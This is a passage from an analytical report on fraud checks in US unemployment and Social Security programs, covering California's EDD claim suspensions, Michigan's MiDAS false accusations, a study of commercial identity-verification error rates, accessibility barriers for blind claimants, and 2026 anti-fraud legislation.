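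EDD gave a very different account in a statement reproduced in the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department*, saying that manual identity verification had stopped 1.6 million fraudulent claims before payment. Timing could explain part of the difference, because the review team finished its work in September 2020, when the surge of false PUA claims had only recently begun. But EDD may also have counted every claimant who failed to complete the check as a fraudster, as it did when it estimated fraud in regular state benefits.

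### The suspension of 1.1 million claims

In December 2020, EDD hired Pondera, an investigations company owned by Thomson Reuters, to search for fraud among nearly 10 million claims filed before it introduced ID.me. EDD then stopped payments on 1.1 million of those claims without warning the claimants, in either December or January 2021 (the Legislative Analyst's Office gives both dates). Claimants had to verify their identity through ID.me to reopen their claims, or EDD would close their accounts permanently.

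EDD eventually confirmed at least 600,000 of the claims as legitimate. The other 500,000 presumably included many fraudulent claims, but also some from genuine claimants who couldn't get through ID.me or didn't try. Even if all 500,000 were fraudulent, more than half of the flagged claims were legitimate.

That is still a much better hit rate than one in 500. But the manual reviews mostly delayed a first payment, while the suspension could cut off someone who was already using the money for rent. EDD could have asked claimants to verify their identity before stopping their payments, though any thieves among them would have collected benefits a little longer.

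The Legislative Analyst's Office later recommended that the legislature reject contracts to keep using the Thomson Reuters software. It pointed out that EDD's use of the software had affected several hundred thousand unemployed workers with legitimate claims, and that automated identity checks had made the software less useful.

### Why a missing reply is not proof of fraud

Genuine claimants may not respond to a request for identification, for example because their benefits have already run out. Thieves also often abandon a claim when someone questions it, so a missing reply isn't enough to show that a claimant was a thief.

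Other legitimate claimants try to respond to fraud checks but can't. When claims surged in 2020, EDD's call center answered fewer than 1% of calls, according to the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021). EDD quadrupled its available call center staff to more than 5,600 people, but they often couldn't help callers, and the share of calls they answered rose only slightly. A claimant who didn't understand a request, or whose documents EDD couldn't read, might never reach anyone who could explain the problem.

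Suppose an agency asks 1,000 claimants for more proof of identity, and 100 of them are thieves. If 90% of the thieves and 20% of the genuine claimants don't respond, that leaves 90 thieves and 180 genuine claimants who haven't responded. Failing to respond is evidence of fraud, because it raises the chance that a claimant is a thief from 10% to 33%. But an agency that counted all 270 as thieves would be wrong about two thirds of them.

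These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how many genuine claimants fail to respond. An agency can estimate that number by contacting a random sample of the people who didn't respond in other ways.

### Michigan's automated accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to automatically accuse claimants of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review of them found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

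The 93% rate is the share of accusations that were wrong, about 13 of every 14, not the share of honest claimants whom Michigan accused. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. That is somewhat less than 93% of 50,000, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same cases.

Michigan pursued these people under their own names, so they were accused claimants rather than suspected impostors. If the packer had lived in Michigan, she would have needed someone to review the facts of her claim, because a perfect match between her face and her license would not have helped her. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had added large fines and penalties automatically.

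The harm went beyond lost benefits. In a 2015 lawsuit, claimants alleged that the false accusations had led the state to seize their paychecks, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2022). Someone who had found a new job could therefore have lost part of their wages over a fraud they hadn't committed.

Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave it final approval 15 months later. It covers people from whom the state wrongly collected money, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). The Ford School reports that the plaintiffs will receive more than the agency had falsely claimed they owed. But a person whose paycheck the state took in 2014 went without that money for almost a decade.

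### A test of five verification products

The California and Michigan examples show what happened after agencies flagged people. A study by university researchers and GSA, which runs Login.gov, measured how often identity verification software rejects genuine people earlier in the process.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people across the United States. Participants tried each product in random order, using their own phones outside a laboratory to photograph their identity document and take a selfie. The researchers reviewed every transaction by hand to keep fraudulent ones out of the results, and gave the products animal names to hide the vendors.

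The table shows the share of genuine people that each product rejected. A group counts as an exception if its rejection rate differed from the product's overall rate by more than the margin.

| Product | Genuine people rejected | Margin, in percentage points | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants did better |
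| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones did worse |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | None |

To set each margin, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from their own participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In each sample, they compared every group's rejection rate with the rate originally measured for that group and recorded the largest difference. These differences showed how much the rates could vary by chance. The method reduces false alarms when a study compares many groups, but it can miss real differences.

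Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another without either group counting as an exception. Only 576 participants reported the darkest skin tones, and Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all rejected them at rates close to the upper limit. So the study is good evidence that Dingo performed worse for some groups, but it doesn't prove that the others performed equally well for everyone.

For some claimants, overall accuracy mattered more than differences between groups. Hedgehog showed no such differences, but it rejected more than half of genuine users. A Black applicant whose state chose Dingo would probably have had a better chance of passing than a white applicant whose state chose Hedgehog.

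These rates don't measure how many people would ultimately lose access to benefits. Participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they couldn't move to better light or retake a blurred photo after a rejection. Actual applicants can often try again, join a video call or visit an office. If everyone rejected by Marmot tried again with the same independent 10.5% chance of failure, 1.1% of all participants would fail twice. Failures are unlikely to be independent, because a worn license or a poor camera will probably cause trouble again. Even if they were independent, Hedgehog would reject 28% of participants twice.

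The study may also understate the problem because it excluded people who dropped out before trying all five products. Those people may have been less comfortable with the technology or had more trouble with it. The study did not report how well each product stopped impostors, so Marmot's low rejection rate could partly reflect a lenient check.

Fatima and colleagues argue that even an error rate above 10% must be compared with the alternatives. Visiting an office is less convenient, and a check that asks only for a name, birth date and Social Security number is more vulnerable to fraud. They suggest that comparing documents with motor vehicle records could improve the results.

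To fix the rejections, an agency would need to know which step caused them. Better instructions might help if most people failed while photographing their license, but the agency might need different software if the face comparison failed. GSA said in *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* that researchers would examine each step, and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. It expected to release the full results in 2025. The published rates show how often the products failed, but the step-by-step analysis doesn't appear to be public.

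### Blind and low-vision claimants

Photographing a license may be the hardest part of claiming a benefit for someone who can't see the screen. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people in the United States, although parts of the paper give the number as 13. They also analysed 219 Reddit posts about identity checks, fraud and related problems with government services.

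One participant was locked out of their Social Security account because the software rejected every photo of their identification and didn't explain the error in a way they could use. Another held the phone at elbow height to keep it steady, then used text recognition or AI software to check that the photo showed the correct side of the card. AI made the identity check possible for this person, so an agency that treated any use of AI as suspicious could shut out more legitimate claimants.

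Codes sent by email caused trouble too. One woman left the verification page to find her code, and when she returned she had to enter her details again, which triggered a new code. A sighted person might have the same problem, but switching between pages takes longer with a screen reader.

Going to an office didn't always solve the problem. Participants described Social Security kiosks with no braille or raised buttons. One participant had to bring a friend to read the screen and say her Social Security number aloud in a public waiting room, so the identity check itself exposed her to identity theft.

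Oommen and Sharma describe this as a security failure caused by poor accessibility. When the official method is unusable, people who still need the benefit may hand their phone to a stranger who offers help or share a password with a relative. An agency that counts only the people who eventually pass would treat these cases as successes, even though it has pushed people into riskier behaviour.

Identity checks can guide people without relying on sight. One participant could use Apple's Face ID without help because sounds and vibrations guided him into position, but he couldn't follow ID.me's visual instructions on his own. Another had verified their identity on a video call with a company employee, who could tell them how to hold the card. ID.me offers video calls too, but the participant said they were almost never available.

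The study explains how verification can fail for blind people, but it can't estimate how often that happens. The researchers recruited a small sample through mailing lists. They found the Reddit posts partly by searching for phrases such as "disability fraud", so the large number of posts about fraud is weak evidence of how common it is. Many of the login problems in those posts were not specific to blind people.

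GSA's study included only people who completed all five tests, so it probably left out claimants who can't take an acceptable photo without help.

### Social Security's phone rules

People who struggle with websites and can't easily travel may depend on phone service. In March 2025 the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, announced that it would stop accepting benefit claims and changes to direct deposit details by phone. People would have to prove their identity online or visit an office. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 states, more than 10% of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to reach an office.

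The agency soon withdrew most of the plan:

| Announced | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | No benefit claims by phone | The agency first exempted disability, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income claims, then all claims |
| April 2025 | Fraud screening and a three-day hold on phone claims | The agency removed the hold in May |
| April 2025 | An online code for changing direct deposit details by phone | Still in force in March 2026 |
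| July 2025 | The same code for four other phone services | The agency made it optional before the planned start |

From April 14, 2025, people could file any type of Social Security claim by phone, but anyone whose claim looked suspicious had to prove their identity in person, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025). The agency expected to flag about 70,000 of the 4.5 million phone claims it receives each year, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *SSA enhances phone claims with fraud detection* (2025).

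The Social Security Administration's screening of more than 110,000 phone claims found only two with a high probability of being fraudulent, according to an internal document described in Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). The agency flagged less than 1% of the claims, but it held every retirement and survivor claim for three days to run the check, so retirement claims took 25% longer to process. The document described a "degradation of public service", though the screening could have missed some fraud or discouraged thieves from calling.

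Changes to direct deposit details were a more serious risk, because a caller who could answer a few personal questions might redirect a real beneficiary's payments, a form of account takeover. Social Security News' *Scope Of The Unauthorized Direct Deposit Change Problem* (2025) reports that the agency's inspector general examined 3,109 cases from the last three months of 2023 in which phone staff changed someone's details, a payment went missing and the details then changed again. The inspector general estimated that thieves had misdirected $2.2 million and found that staff did not always properly verify 25,638 callers, according to NTD's *Social Security Misdirected an Estimated $2.2 Million in Benefit Payments, Audit Reveals* (2025).

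Public claims put the danger much higher. Aram Moghaddassi, an engineer at DOGE, said on television that fraudsters made 40% of the calls to change direct deposit details. The agency's 40% figure was actually the share of direct deposit *fraud* that involved a phone call. For example, if 1,000 out of a million calls were fraudulent, and thieves committed another 1,500 frauds online or in person, 40% of the fraud would involve the phone but only 0.1% of the calls would be fraudulent.

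The agency also repeated California's mistake of treating a missing reply as a sign of fraud. In about a month, its new tools flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers for which someone had requested a change by phone and failed a security check. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), a spokesperson said that up to 72% of these callers had not resubmitted their requests and called this "a strong indicator" that many attempts might not have been legitimate. Some of those people could have been genuine beneficiaries who gave up or asked their bank to make the change instead. The agency estimated that the tools had saved $19.9 million, but that figure is hard to trust without knowing how many of the callers were thieves.

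In July the Social Security Administration filed a plan to require an online code for four more phone services. *SSA to make planned ID checks for additional phone transactions ‘entirely optional’* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that after advocates objected, the agency said the code would be "entirely optional". The agency told Axios that it had always intended the code to be optional (*Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional*, 2025). Government Executive (2025) reports that the revised filing said staff could use the old personal questions instead, but internal instructions didn't mention that option for direct deposit changes.

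According to the Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), by March 2026 the stricter rules applied only to direct deposit changes. Suppose the packer's retired mother changes banks and calls the agency. She joins a queue for a callback, then has to log in to her online account and read an eight-digit code to the employee. If she has no account, creating one requires uploading an identity document and a selfie through ID.me or Login.gov. The phone option therefore depends on the same online check she may have been trying to avoid.

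A claimant can instead ask her bank to make the change or visit an office. If severe restrictions prevent her from doing both the online check and the visit, a manager can let her answer personal questions in cases of "dire need". This exception could help someone who is housebound, but an employee must interview her first, and the manager can refuse.

The agency estimates that about 2.64 million people a year will go through this process. It expects only about 529,000 of them to get help with the change by phone using the code, and 2.08 million, or 79%, to drop out and use another method. That may be easy for people whose bank can update the details. But the agency assumes that everyone who drops out finds another method, so its estimate doesn't measure how many people fail to change their details at all.

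### How the fraud rate changes who gets rejected

A fraud check that has the same error rates in two programs can reject mostly fraudulent applicants in one and mostly legitimate applicants in the other, if fraud is much rarer there. The share of all applicants who are fraudulent is called the *base rate*.

The share of rejected applicants who are fraudulent is *fd* / (*fd* + (1 − *f*)*r*), where *f* is the share of all applicants who are fraudulent, *d* is the share of fraudulent applicants the check catches, and *r* is the share of legitimate applicants it rejects.

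The table applies this to a million applicants, assuming that the check catches 90% of fraud and has Marmot's 10.5% false rejection rate, with no second attempts. Two of the fraud rates come from the California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities 2021* (2021), which identified 0.74% of regular UI payments and 24.42% of PUA payments as fraudulent. These are shares of money rather than applicants, so they are only a rough guide.

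| Applicants who are fraudulent | Fraudulent applicants rejected | Genuine applicants rejected | Share of rejected applicants who are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74% (regular UI) | 6,660 | 104,223 | 6% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 99,750 | 31% |
| 24.42% (PUA) | 219,780 | 79,359 | 73% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 52,500 | 90% |

Suppose a state introduces this check when fraud is as common as it was in PUA. About three quarters of the people it rejects are thieves, so staff learn to suspect rejected applicants. When the emergency program ends, the state keeps the check for regular benefits, where fraud is rarer. The check is as accurate as before, but only about one in 17 rejected applicants is now a thief, so staff who still treat rejection as proof of fraud will nearly always be wrong.

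This doesn't prove that the state should remove the check. Fraud may have fallen partly because thieves know about the check, and they could return if it were removed. But evidence from the crisis can't justify keeping it indefinitely. The state would have to compare the fraud the check now prevents, including through deterrence, with the harm to genuine applicants, who now make up a much larger share of the people it rejects.

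A surge of claims filed by AI agents would instead raise the base rate of fraud. In the 5% case, 950,000 applicants are genuine and 50,000 are fraudulent. If agents raise the number of fraudulent applicants to 950,000, half of all applications are false. The check still rejects 99,750 genuine people, but the share of rejected applicants who are fraudulent rises from 31% to 90%. An agency that tracked only that share would wrongly think the check had improved.

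The number of impostors who pass would also rise, from 5,000 to 95,000. To bring it back to 5,000, the agency would have to catch about 99.5% of fraudulent applications. A stricter threshold could do that, but probably only by rejecting many more genuine applicants, as with the virtual camera detector.

Genuine applicants would also wait longer to have a mistaken rejection corrected. In the original case, the check rejects 144,750 applicants. If all of them requested a manual review and staff could handle 2,000 a day, roughly EDD's capacity at the start of the pandemic, the reviews would take 72 days. After the surge, the check rejects 954,750 applicants, and the same staff would need 477 days.

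Many thieves would not request a review, which makes it easier for staff to find the genuine applicants among those who do. AI agents could remove that advantage by replying to every letter and appealing every rejection for thieves. A thief might then send a prompt, complete reply, while the packer sent none because she couldn't reach anyone who could explain what EDD wanted.

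## Which measures reduce fraud without shutting claimants out?

The most promising measures are smaller first payments and checks against wage and bank records before an agency pays. They limit what a thief can collect, and they work even if nobody can tell that a face is AI-generated. The checks can still hurt genuine claimants if an agency treats every mismatch as fraud. Making everyone appear in person would do more to stop mass filing, but some genuine claimants can't easily travel.

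The table compares the main measures by the stage of a claim they protect, how well they would work if AI agents made fraud attempts easy and numerous, the burden they place on genuine claimants, and the evidence for them.

| Measure | Stage | If attempts are cheap and numerous | Cost to genuine claimants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller first payments | Payment | Limits the loss on each claim | Back pay arrives later | Fraud fell in California after a similar change, but other changes came at the same time |
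| Wage records | Eligibility check | Stops invented workers, but not thieves who use a real worker's record | Delays when records are wrong or missing | Indirect: PUA, which had no such check, lost the most |
| Death records | Identity proofing | Stops only claims in dead people's names | Rare, but serious for anyone wrongly listed as dead | Treasury's own savings totals |
| Bank account ownership | Payment | Works unless groups can open accounts in victims' names | Delays for people who use someone else's account | Banks returned much of the money stolen from Washington State |
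| Shared accounts and devices | Application and payment | Catches groups that reuse them | Suspicion of families, shelters and caseworkers | Mostly from companies that sell detection |
| In-person proofing | Identity proofing | Works well, because each claim needs a person | Travel, time off, inaccessible offices | Little that measures fraud |
| Digital driver's license | Identity proofing | Works well after secure enrolment | Requires a license and a suitable phone | Little that measures fraud |

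### Smaller first payments

Ending automatic backdating reduced what a thief could collect from a new PUA claim. A program can limit losses further by paying in stages. Maimon recommends an initial payment for immediate needs, with later payments depending on verification.

Suppose the packer in Fresno applies eight weeks after losing her job, and the state owes her $300 for each of those weeks. The state could pay the whole $2,400 on approval and then $300 a week. Or it could add one week of back pay to each weekly payment, so that she receives $600 a week. After eight weekly payments, she has $4,800 either way. But if a thief filed the claim and the state noticed after two weekly payments, he would have $1,200 under the second schedule instead of $3,000 under the first.

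Paying in stages works equally well against a hired typist and an AI agent, but it doesn't make very cheap attempts unprofitable. At $3 per attempt, it raises the share of claims that must succeed for a group to break even from 0.1% to only 0.25%. If each attempt also needed a $150 bank account, paying in stages would raise the break-even rate from 5.1% to about 13%, which is much harder to reach. The saving also depends on how quickly the state reacts, and there is none if the state takes eight weeks to notice the theft.

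The packer may need the $2,400 now for overdue rent. A state could release the money early to anyone who completes a stronger identity check. The state would also have to make sure someone answers the phone, because if her verification stalls, the initial payment could be the only one she gets.

### Prompt payment and the right to a hearing

The Social Security Act limits how long a state can delay regular unemployment benefits. It requires states to use methods "reasonably calculated to insure full payment of unemployment compensation when due". California interviewed claimants and paid those it found eligible, but if a former employer appealed, it stopped paying until a referee had ruled. In *California Human Resources Department v. Java* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that this practice violated the act, because Congress wanted benefits to reach workers soon after they lost their wages.

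Under *Java*, a state can still check identity before it finds a claimant eligible, but long, automatic holds on approved claims are legally risky. Paying benefits for past weeks in stages could raise the same problem in regular unemployment insurance, because the state owes the packer for those weeks once it approves her claim. Congress has more freedom with an emergency program, since it can write the payment schedule into the law that creates the program.

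The Social Security Act also requires states to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. The Constitution adds a right to due process, which generally means notice and a chance to respond. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to decide what an agency must do before it stops a benefit. Courts consider how much the person could lose, how likely the agency's procedure is to lead to a mistake, and whether a better procedure would be worth the burden on the government.

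California's suspension of 1.1 million claims looks bad by this test. Claimants could lose money they were living on, more than half the claims were legitimate, and a warning letter would have cost little by comparison.

A useful notice would tell the packer which record didn't match and how to correct it. The state also has to send it to the right person. If a thief filed the claim, an email to the address on the form reaches only the thief, whose AI agent might answer it within minutes. A letter to the address in the packer's official records could alert her to the theft.

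### Matching records before payment

AI makes fake pay stubs easier to produce, so records that come directly from employers, banks or other agencies are becoming more valuable. Maimon recommends checking income and employment against tax, payroll or state wage records instead of documents that applicants upload. Software can run these checks on a million claims almost as easily as on a thousand. They won't stop a thief who files under a real worker's identity, though, because the records will show that worker's real wages.

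A bank account is worth checking because agents can't easily replace it. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act (H.R. 8463). The bill would require federal agencies to confirm, before certifying a payment, that the account is open and belongs to the payee or the payee's valid designee (Congressional Record, 2026). In Washington State, banks returned some fraudulent payments because the names didn't match, so an earlier check could have stopped those payments from going out. A group that had opened accounts in its victims' names would still pass. If the packer has no bank account and uses her mother's, she would need the exception for designees to be easy to use.

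The bill would also expand Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that lets agencies compare payees with death records and other data. States can also use it for the federally funded programs they run. A law signed on February 10, 2026 already gives the service permanent access to Social Security's complete death records. Without that law, the authority to share them would have expired at the end of the year, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *With Rising Concerns Over Fraud, Taxpayer Protection Legislation to Halt Improper Payments* (2026).

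Death matching is cheap and seems worthwhile, but the savings are small compared with total fraud. According to a report sponsored by the verification company Socure and described in Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind*, Treasury's pilot identified, prevented or recovered $113.5 million in its first year, about 23 times what it cost. That is roughly 0.05% of $233 billion, GAO's lowest estimate of annual federal fraud losses. In July 2026 Treasury announced that it had kept $99 million from going to dead people, according to Citizens Against Government Waste's *Treasury Buries Payments to the Deceased*. The two totals may overlap.

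In fiscal year 2024, only 4% of federal programs had completed the legal steps needed to use all of the service's databases. Treasury and the White House budget office have since cut the process from more than a year to a few months. The same Socure-sponsored report cites an estimate that 19 datasets could prevent $28 billion in improper payments, but that figure includes honest errors, so the effect on fraud would be smaller.

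A correct data match can still lead to the wrong decision. In *Protecting the Safety Net*, Talcove (2026), who runs LexisNexis Special Services, a seller of identity and fraud checks, told the Senate that federal officials had found more than 3.2 million people enrolled in Medicaid in more than one state. He called much of this duplicate enrolment fraud, but some of these people may have moved and left an old enrolment open. Closing the old enrolment would be right, but an agency that saw only a duplicate might close the one the person needs.

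Death records can be wrong too. If Social Security mistakenly listed the packer as dead, Do Not Pay could spread that mistake to every program that used it. The February law requires "clear and convincing evidence" before Social Security records a death in the shared data, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary, *Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act*. Agencies with sharing agreements must also receive notice of errors. Both rules should help, but the packer would still need someone at EDD to restart her payments.

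### What happens to the data

Privacy advocates worry about how the government will use an expanded Do Not Pay. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told FedScoop that people won't know the government is using their information to monitor them continuously. According to FedScoop's *Fraud-focused bills passed by House follow ‘DOGE playbook,’ privacy experts warn*, the Center for Democracy & Technology found that combining government data in other countries had produced mismatches that wrongly denied people benefits.

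H.R. 8463 addresses some of these concerns. An agency would generally learn only whether a record matched, the level of confidence in the result and which sources the system had used. Staff couldn't browse the underlying records or reconstruct them through repeated queries. The Data Foundation (2026) praised the bill's "strong privacy architecture". But the bill also allows information from the system to be used for federal or state law enforcement and investigations, including those unrelated to benefit fraud. Claimants may not expect information from a bank account check to be used this way.

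The bill would prohibit staff from acting against someone solely because of a match. They would also have to verify eligibility independently before acting, but only "when necessary or appropriate" or when other law requires it. That wording leaves agencies too much discretion. A stronger rule would require them to contact the claimant and check a second source before stopping any payment, unless they had good reason to think a thief controlled the account.

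### Shared accounts and devices

One bank account might receive an unemployment payment from California, a tax refund and a student aid refund, each under a different name. The three agencies might not notice anything unusual. Comparing accounts across programs would reveal the pattern, and Maimon recommends comparing devices and addresses too. Maimon would use these signals to send more claims to manual review, including small ones, because criminals often test a program with a small claim first.

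Shared details are weak evidence of fraud, so it is sensible to review these claims rather than deny them automatically. A couple may share an account, dozens of people may give a shelter's address, and strangers may submit claims from the same library computer. Review gives them a chance to explain. Maimon also suggests checking how long a phone number or email address has belonged to an identity. That could catch newly invented identities, but it would also make people who often change phone numbers look suspicious.

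Fraud groups may already be leaving fewer of these clues. Socure analysed nearly 100 million consumer transactions and found that, among fraudsters, its measure of links between identities and email addresses fell by 13% between November 2023 and August 2025, while its measure for street addresses fell by 10%. The sponsored report that Biometric Update describes suggests fraudsters are deliberately avoiding reuse. The declines could also reflect a change in the types of fraud in Socure's data, which aren't specific to benefits.

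Even a group that automates heavily can leave a pattern. One group in Socure's data used AI to create 24,148 synthetic identities and submitted 35,894 applications with them in about a month. It had bought only 340 internet domains, so an average of 71 identities shared each one. A careful group could easily spread its identities across ordinary email services, but it would have more trouble finding thousands of separate bank accounts. Shared bank accounts are therefore likely to remain a better clue than shared email domains or devices.

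### In-person checks at post offices

Claimants once applied for unemployment benefits in person. According to the Niskanen Center, that changed after the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, when states moved unemployment staff to call centers and people began applying online or by phone. The Niskanen Center proposes bringing back some in-person steps and letting people who live far from a job center verify their identity at a post office.

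In-person identity checks would work well against mass filing because an AI agent can't stand at a counter. If a group paid a stand-in $60 per visit, its cost per attempt would rise from $3 to $63, which more than cancels the illustrative saving from using agents for paperwork. The stand-in would also need a forged physical document and risk arrest, especially if he returned under another name.

The number of visits may be manageable even in a crisis. California sent 1.3 million claims to manual identity checks in early summer 2020. At ten minutes per visit, those claims would have needed about 217,000 hours of staff time, or roughly 400 full-time clerks for three months, not counting queues or repeat visits. EDD put far more staff than that on its phones that year.

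Requiring travel to a post office would be harder to justify for some claimants. The Niskanen Center suggests video appointments in rural areas and exceptions for people who would struggle to make the trip, such as those with physical disabilities. Video would let thieves use face swaps again, so sending an employee or accepting a trusted local caseworker's confirmation would be better in those cases. A blind person who gets to a post office without difficulty can still find it inaccessible. Making the visit one of several options would avoid most of these problems, though thieves would choose whichever option was easiest to cheat.

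There is little evidence that in-person checks reduce fraud. The Niskanen Center points to an existing program of mandatory in-person meetings, which it says shortened the time people collected benefits by three weeks. The program also helps people find work, so the shorter claims don't show that it stopped impostors. Some claimants may also have lost benefits because they missed a meeting.

### Digital driver's licenses

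A digital driver's license replaces a photograph of a card with a cryptographic signature. The state's motor vehicle department signs a claimant's details and links them to a secret key on her phone. When she applies for benefits, the agency sends a random number, and her phone signs it with the key. The agency then checks both signatures. An AI-generated license would fail, however realistic it looks, because it has no valid signature. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because the number has changed.

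This protects identity proofing even when attackers can make many attempts, since generating a million images doesn't help anyone guess the key. The weak point is enrolment, where a thief who successfully impersonates the packer in the department's app can put her license on his own phone and use it to pass later checks. The department can compare his face with her photo on file, but if it does this remotely, the thief can try the same attacks as before. Someone who knows her phone's passcode may also be able to use the license without her.

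A state that made digital licenses compulsory would shut out people who have no smartphone or no license. Making them optional would let people like the packer finish in seconds and leave staff more time for everyone else. Login.gov now accepts mobile licenses, but there is little public evidence yet on how much benefit fraud they prevent.

### Claimants who use AI agents or human helpers

Suppose a caseworker at a Fresno charity uses a form-filling tool to file 40 claims a week for clients who are disabled or struggle with English. Her work looks a lot like a fraud group's because dozens of similarly worded claims come quickly from one device. If the state blocks such tools, she can help fewer people, while a thief is more likely to disguise the automation or hire typists, as fraud groups did in 2020.

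A block on automation would also cause trouble for disabled people who apply alone. Some rely on software that reads and operates web pages, and one blind person Oommen and Sharma interviewed used AI to check a photo of their identification. The block would therefore do the most harm to people who need automation and have no reason to hide that they use it. Limiting suspicious volume makes more sense, provided that caseworkers can register for an exception.

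A better system would let the packer prove her identity once and then authorize an agent for particular tasks. She might let it upload documents and answer routine questions until her claim ends, but not change her bank account. EDD would record what the agent did, and she could cancel its permission at any time. The agent could prepare her certification every two weeks, but she would have to confirm that she was still available for work, because the agent might not have that information.

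The charity could have its own login, with a list of clients who had agreed to its help. EDD would have to check the charity, since fraud groups could register a false one as easily as they registered false employers in Colorado. EDD would also need to let clients remove a helper without the helper's cooperation, because a relative or caseworker can steal benefits too.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical way to support this kind of permission. It would give each agent a cryptographic identity, record which model the agent runs, monitor whether its behaviour changes, and tie its actions to a responsible person through a permission that expires. For benefit programs, the link to a person is the most useful part, but it is only as reliable as the check on that person. If a thief passes identity proofing as the packer, he can authorize his own agent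 in her name, and investigators who follow the record will be led to her.

Giving agents identities wouldn't limit how many a group could run, either. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system in which agents prove that they hold a credential by responding to a fresh challenge. On a public test network, the process took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees. The packer could afford that, but so could a group with a thousand agents. The design also depends on credentials being issued correctly, and a benefits thief would try to deceive the issuer.

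*Proof of personhood* means showing that a credential belongs to a real human who has only one, ideally without revealing who they are. EDD could use it to stop one person from opening a thousand accounts or taking a hundred places in a phone queue. But a benefit claim also requires proof of *which* human is applying, which proof of personhood doesn't provide. Fraud groups could pay people to lend their credentials, much as they pay money mules, though each claim would then cost them more and involve a potential witness. A system that relied on face or eye scans would create another barrier for people who can't complete them.

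### The federal task force and Congress in 2026

On March 16, 2026, President Trump created the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, which the Vice President chairs. The White House's *Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud* (2026) gave agencies 30 days to identify the transactions most vulnerable to fraud, which could include new enrolments and changes to where payments go. The task force had 60 days to coordinate minimum controls, such as proof of identity and checks before payment, and agencies had 90 days to submit plans. The order also told the task force to look for ways to withhold federal money from states with inadequate controls.

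The order's focus on changed payment details is useful because account takeover bypasses most earlier checks. But much of the order concerns other kinds of fraud. One of its main examples is a Minnesota nonprofit that claimed money for millions of children's meals it never served, which stricter identity checks on the children's parents would not have stopped.

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395, "Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud"* (2026) suggests that the order's emphasis on checks before payment might reduce losses. According to the paper, the rest of the order is less certain to work because sharing data may require new laws, some states may lack money to upgrade their systems, and states could challenge the withholding of funds in court. It also says that better access to Do Not Pay may achieve less than supporters expect.

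The House moved in the same direction in June, when it passed a package of bills described in the House Oversight Committee's *House Passes 11 Oversight Committee Bills to Stop Fraud in Federal Programs*. H.R. 8463, among the least contentious, passed by voice vote and went to the Senate, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us's *Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act*.

The House passed the Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act (H.R. 8312) by 240 votes to 181. The bill would make the pandemic oversight committee's data analysis permanent and create a new inspector general's office inside the Treasury. *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that many Democrats opposed it because of privacy concerns and fears of political influence on inspectors general.

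Oversight Committee chair James Comer argued in the Congressional Record that the pandemic committee could have prevented up to $79 billion in fraudulent payments if it had existed earlier. The figure appears to be the pandemic committee's estimate of payments to people with questionable Social Security numbers. Only about an eighth of that came from unemployment programs, and some of the mismatches were probably innocent.

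The Stopping Fraudulent Payments Act (H.R. 8464) was the most disputed, passing 218 to 200. It would let the Treasury halt payments it considered to be at elevated risk of fraud. Bloomberg Government's *House Passes More Bills Targeting Fraud in Payments* (2026) describes this as a potentially dramatic expansion of the administration's power to disallow payments. The bill's definition of a "fraud risk indicator" includes an anomalous pattern or an increase in payment volume that would cause the government a financial loss. Genuine unemployment payments rise sharply in every recession, so an official could mistake that rise for a sign of fraud.

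H.R. 8463 uses almost the same definition, but directs agencies to apply such indicators when they assess a program's risk. A vague indicator does much less harm when it prompts an assessment than when it lets the Treasury stop payments.

In September the House also passed the PROOF Act, which would require states to give the Justice Department their records on the federal programs they run, according to Hindustan Times' *House passes two anti-fraud bills; what it means for states* (2026). The records could help prosecutors find groups committing fraud across state lines, but sharing them could also discourage eligible people from applying if they fear what prosecutors might do with their information.

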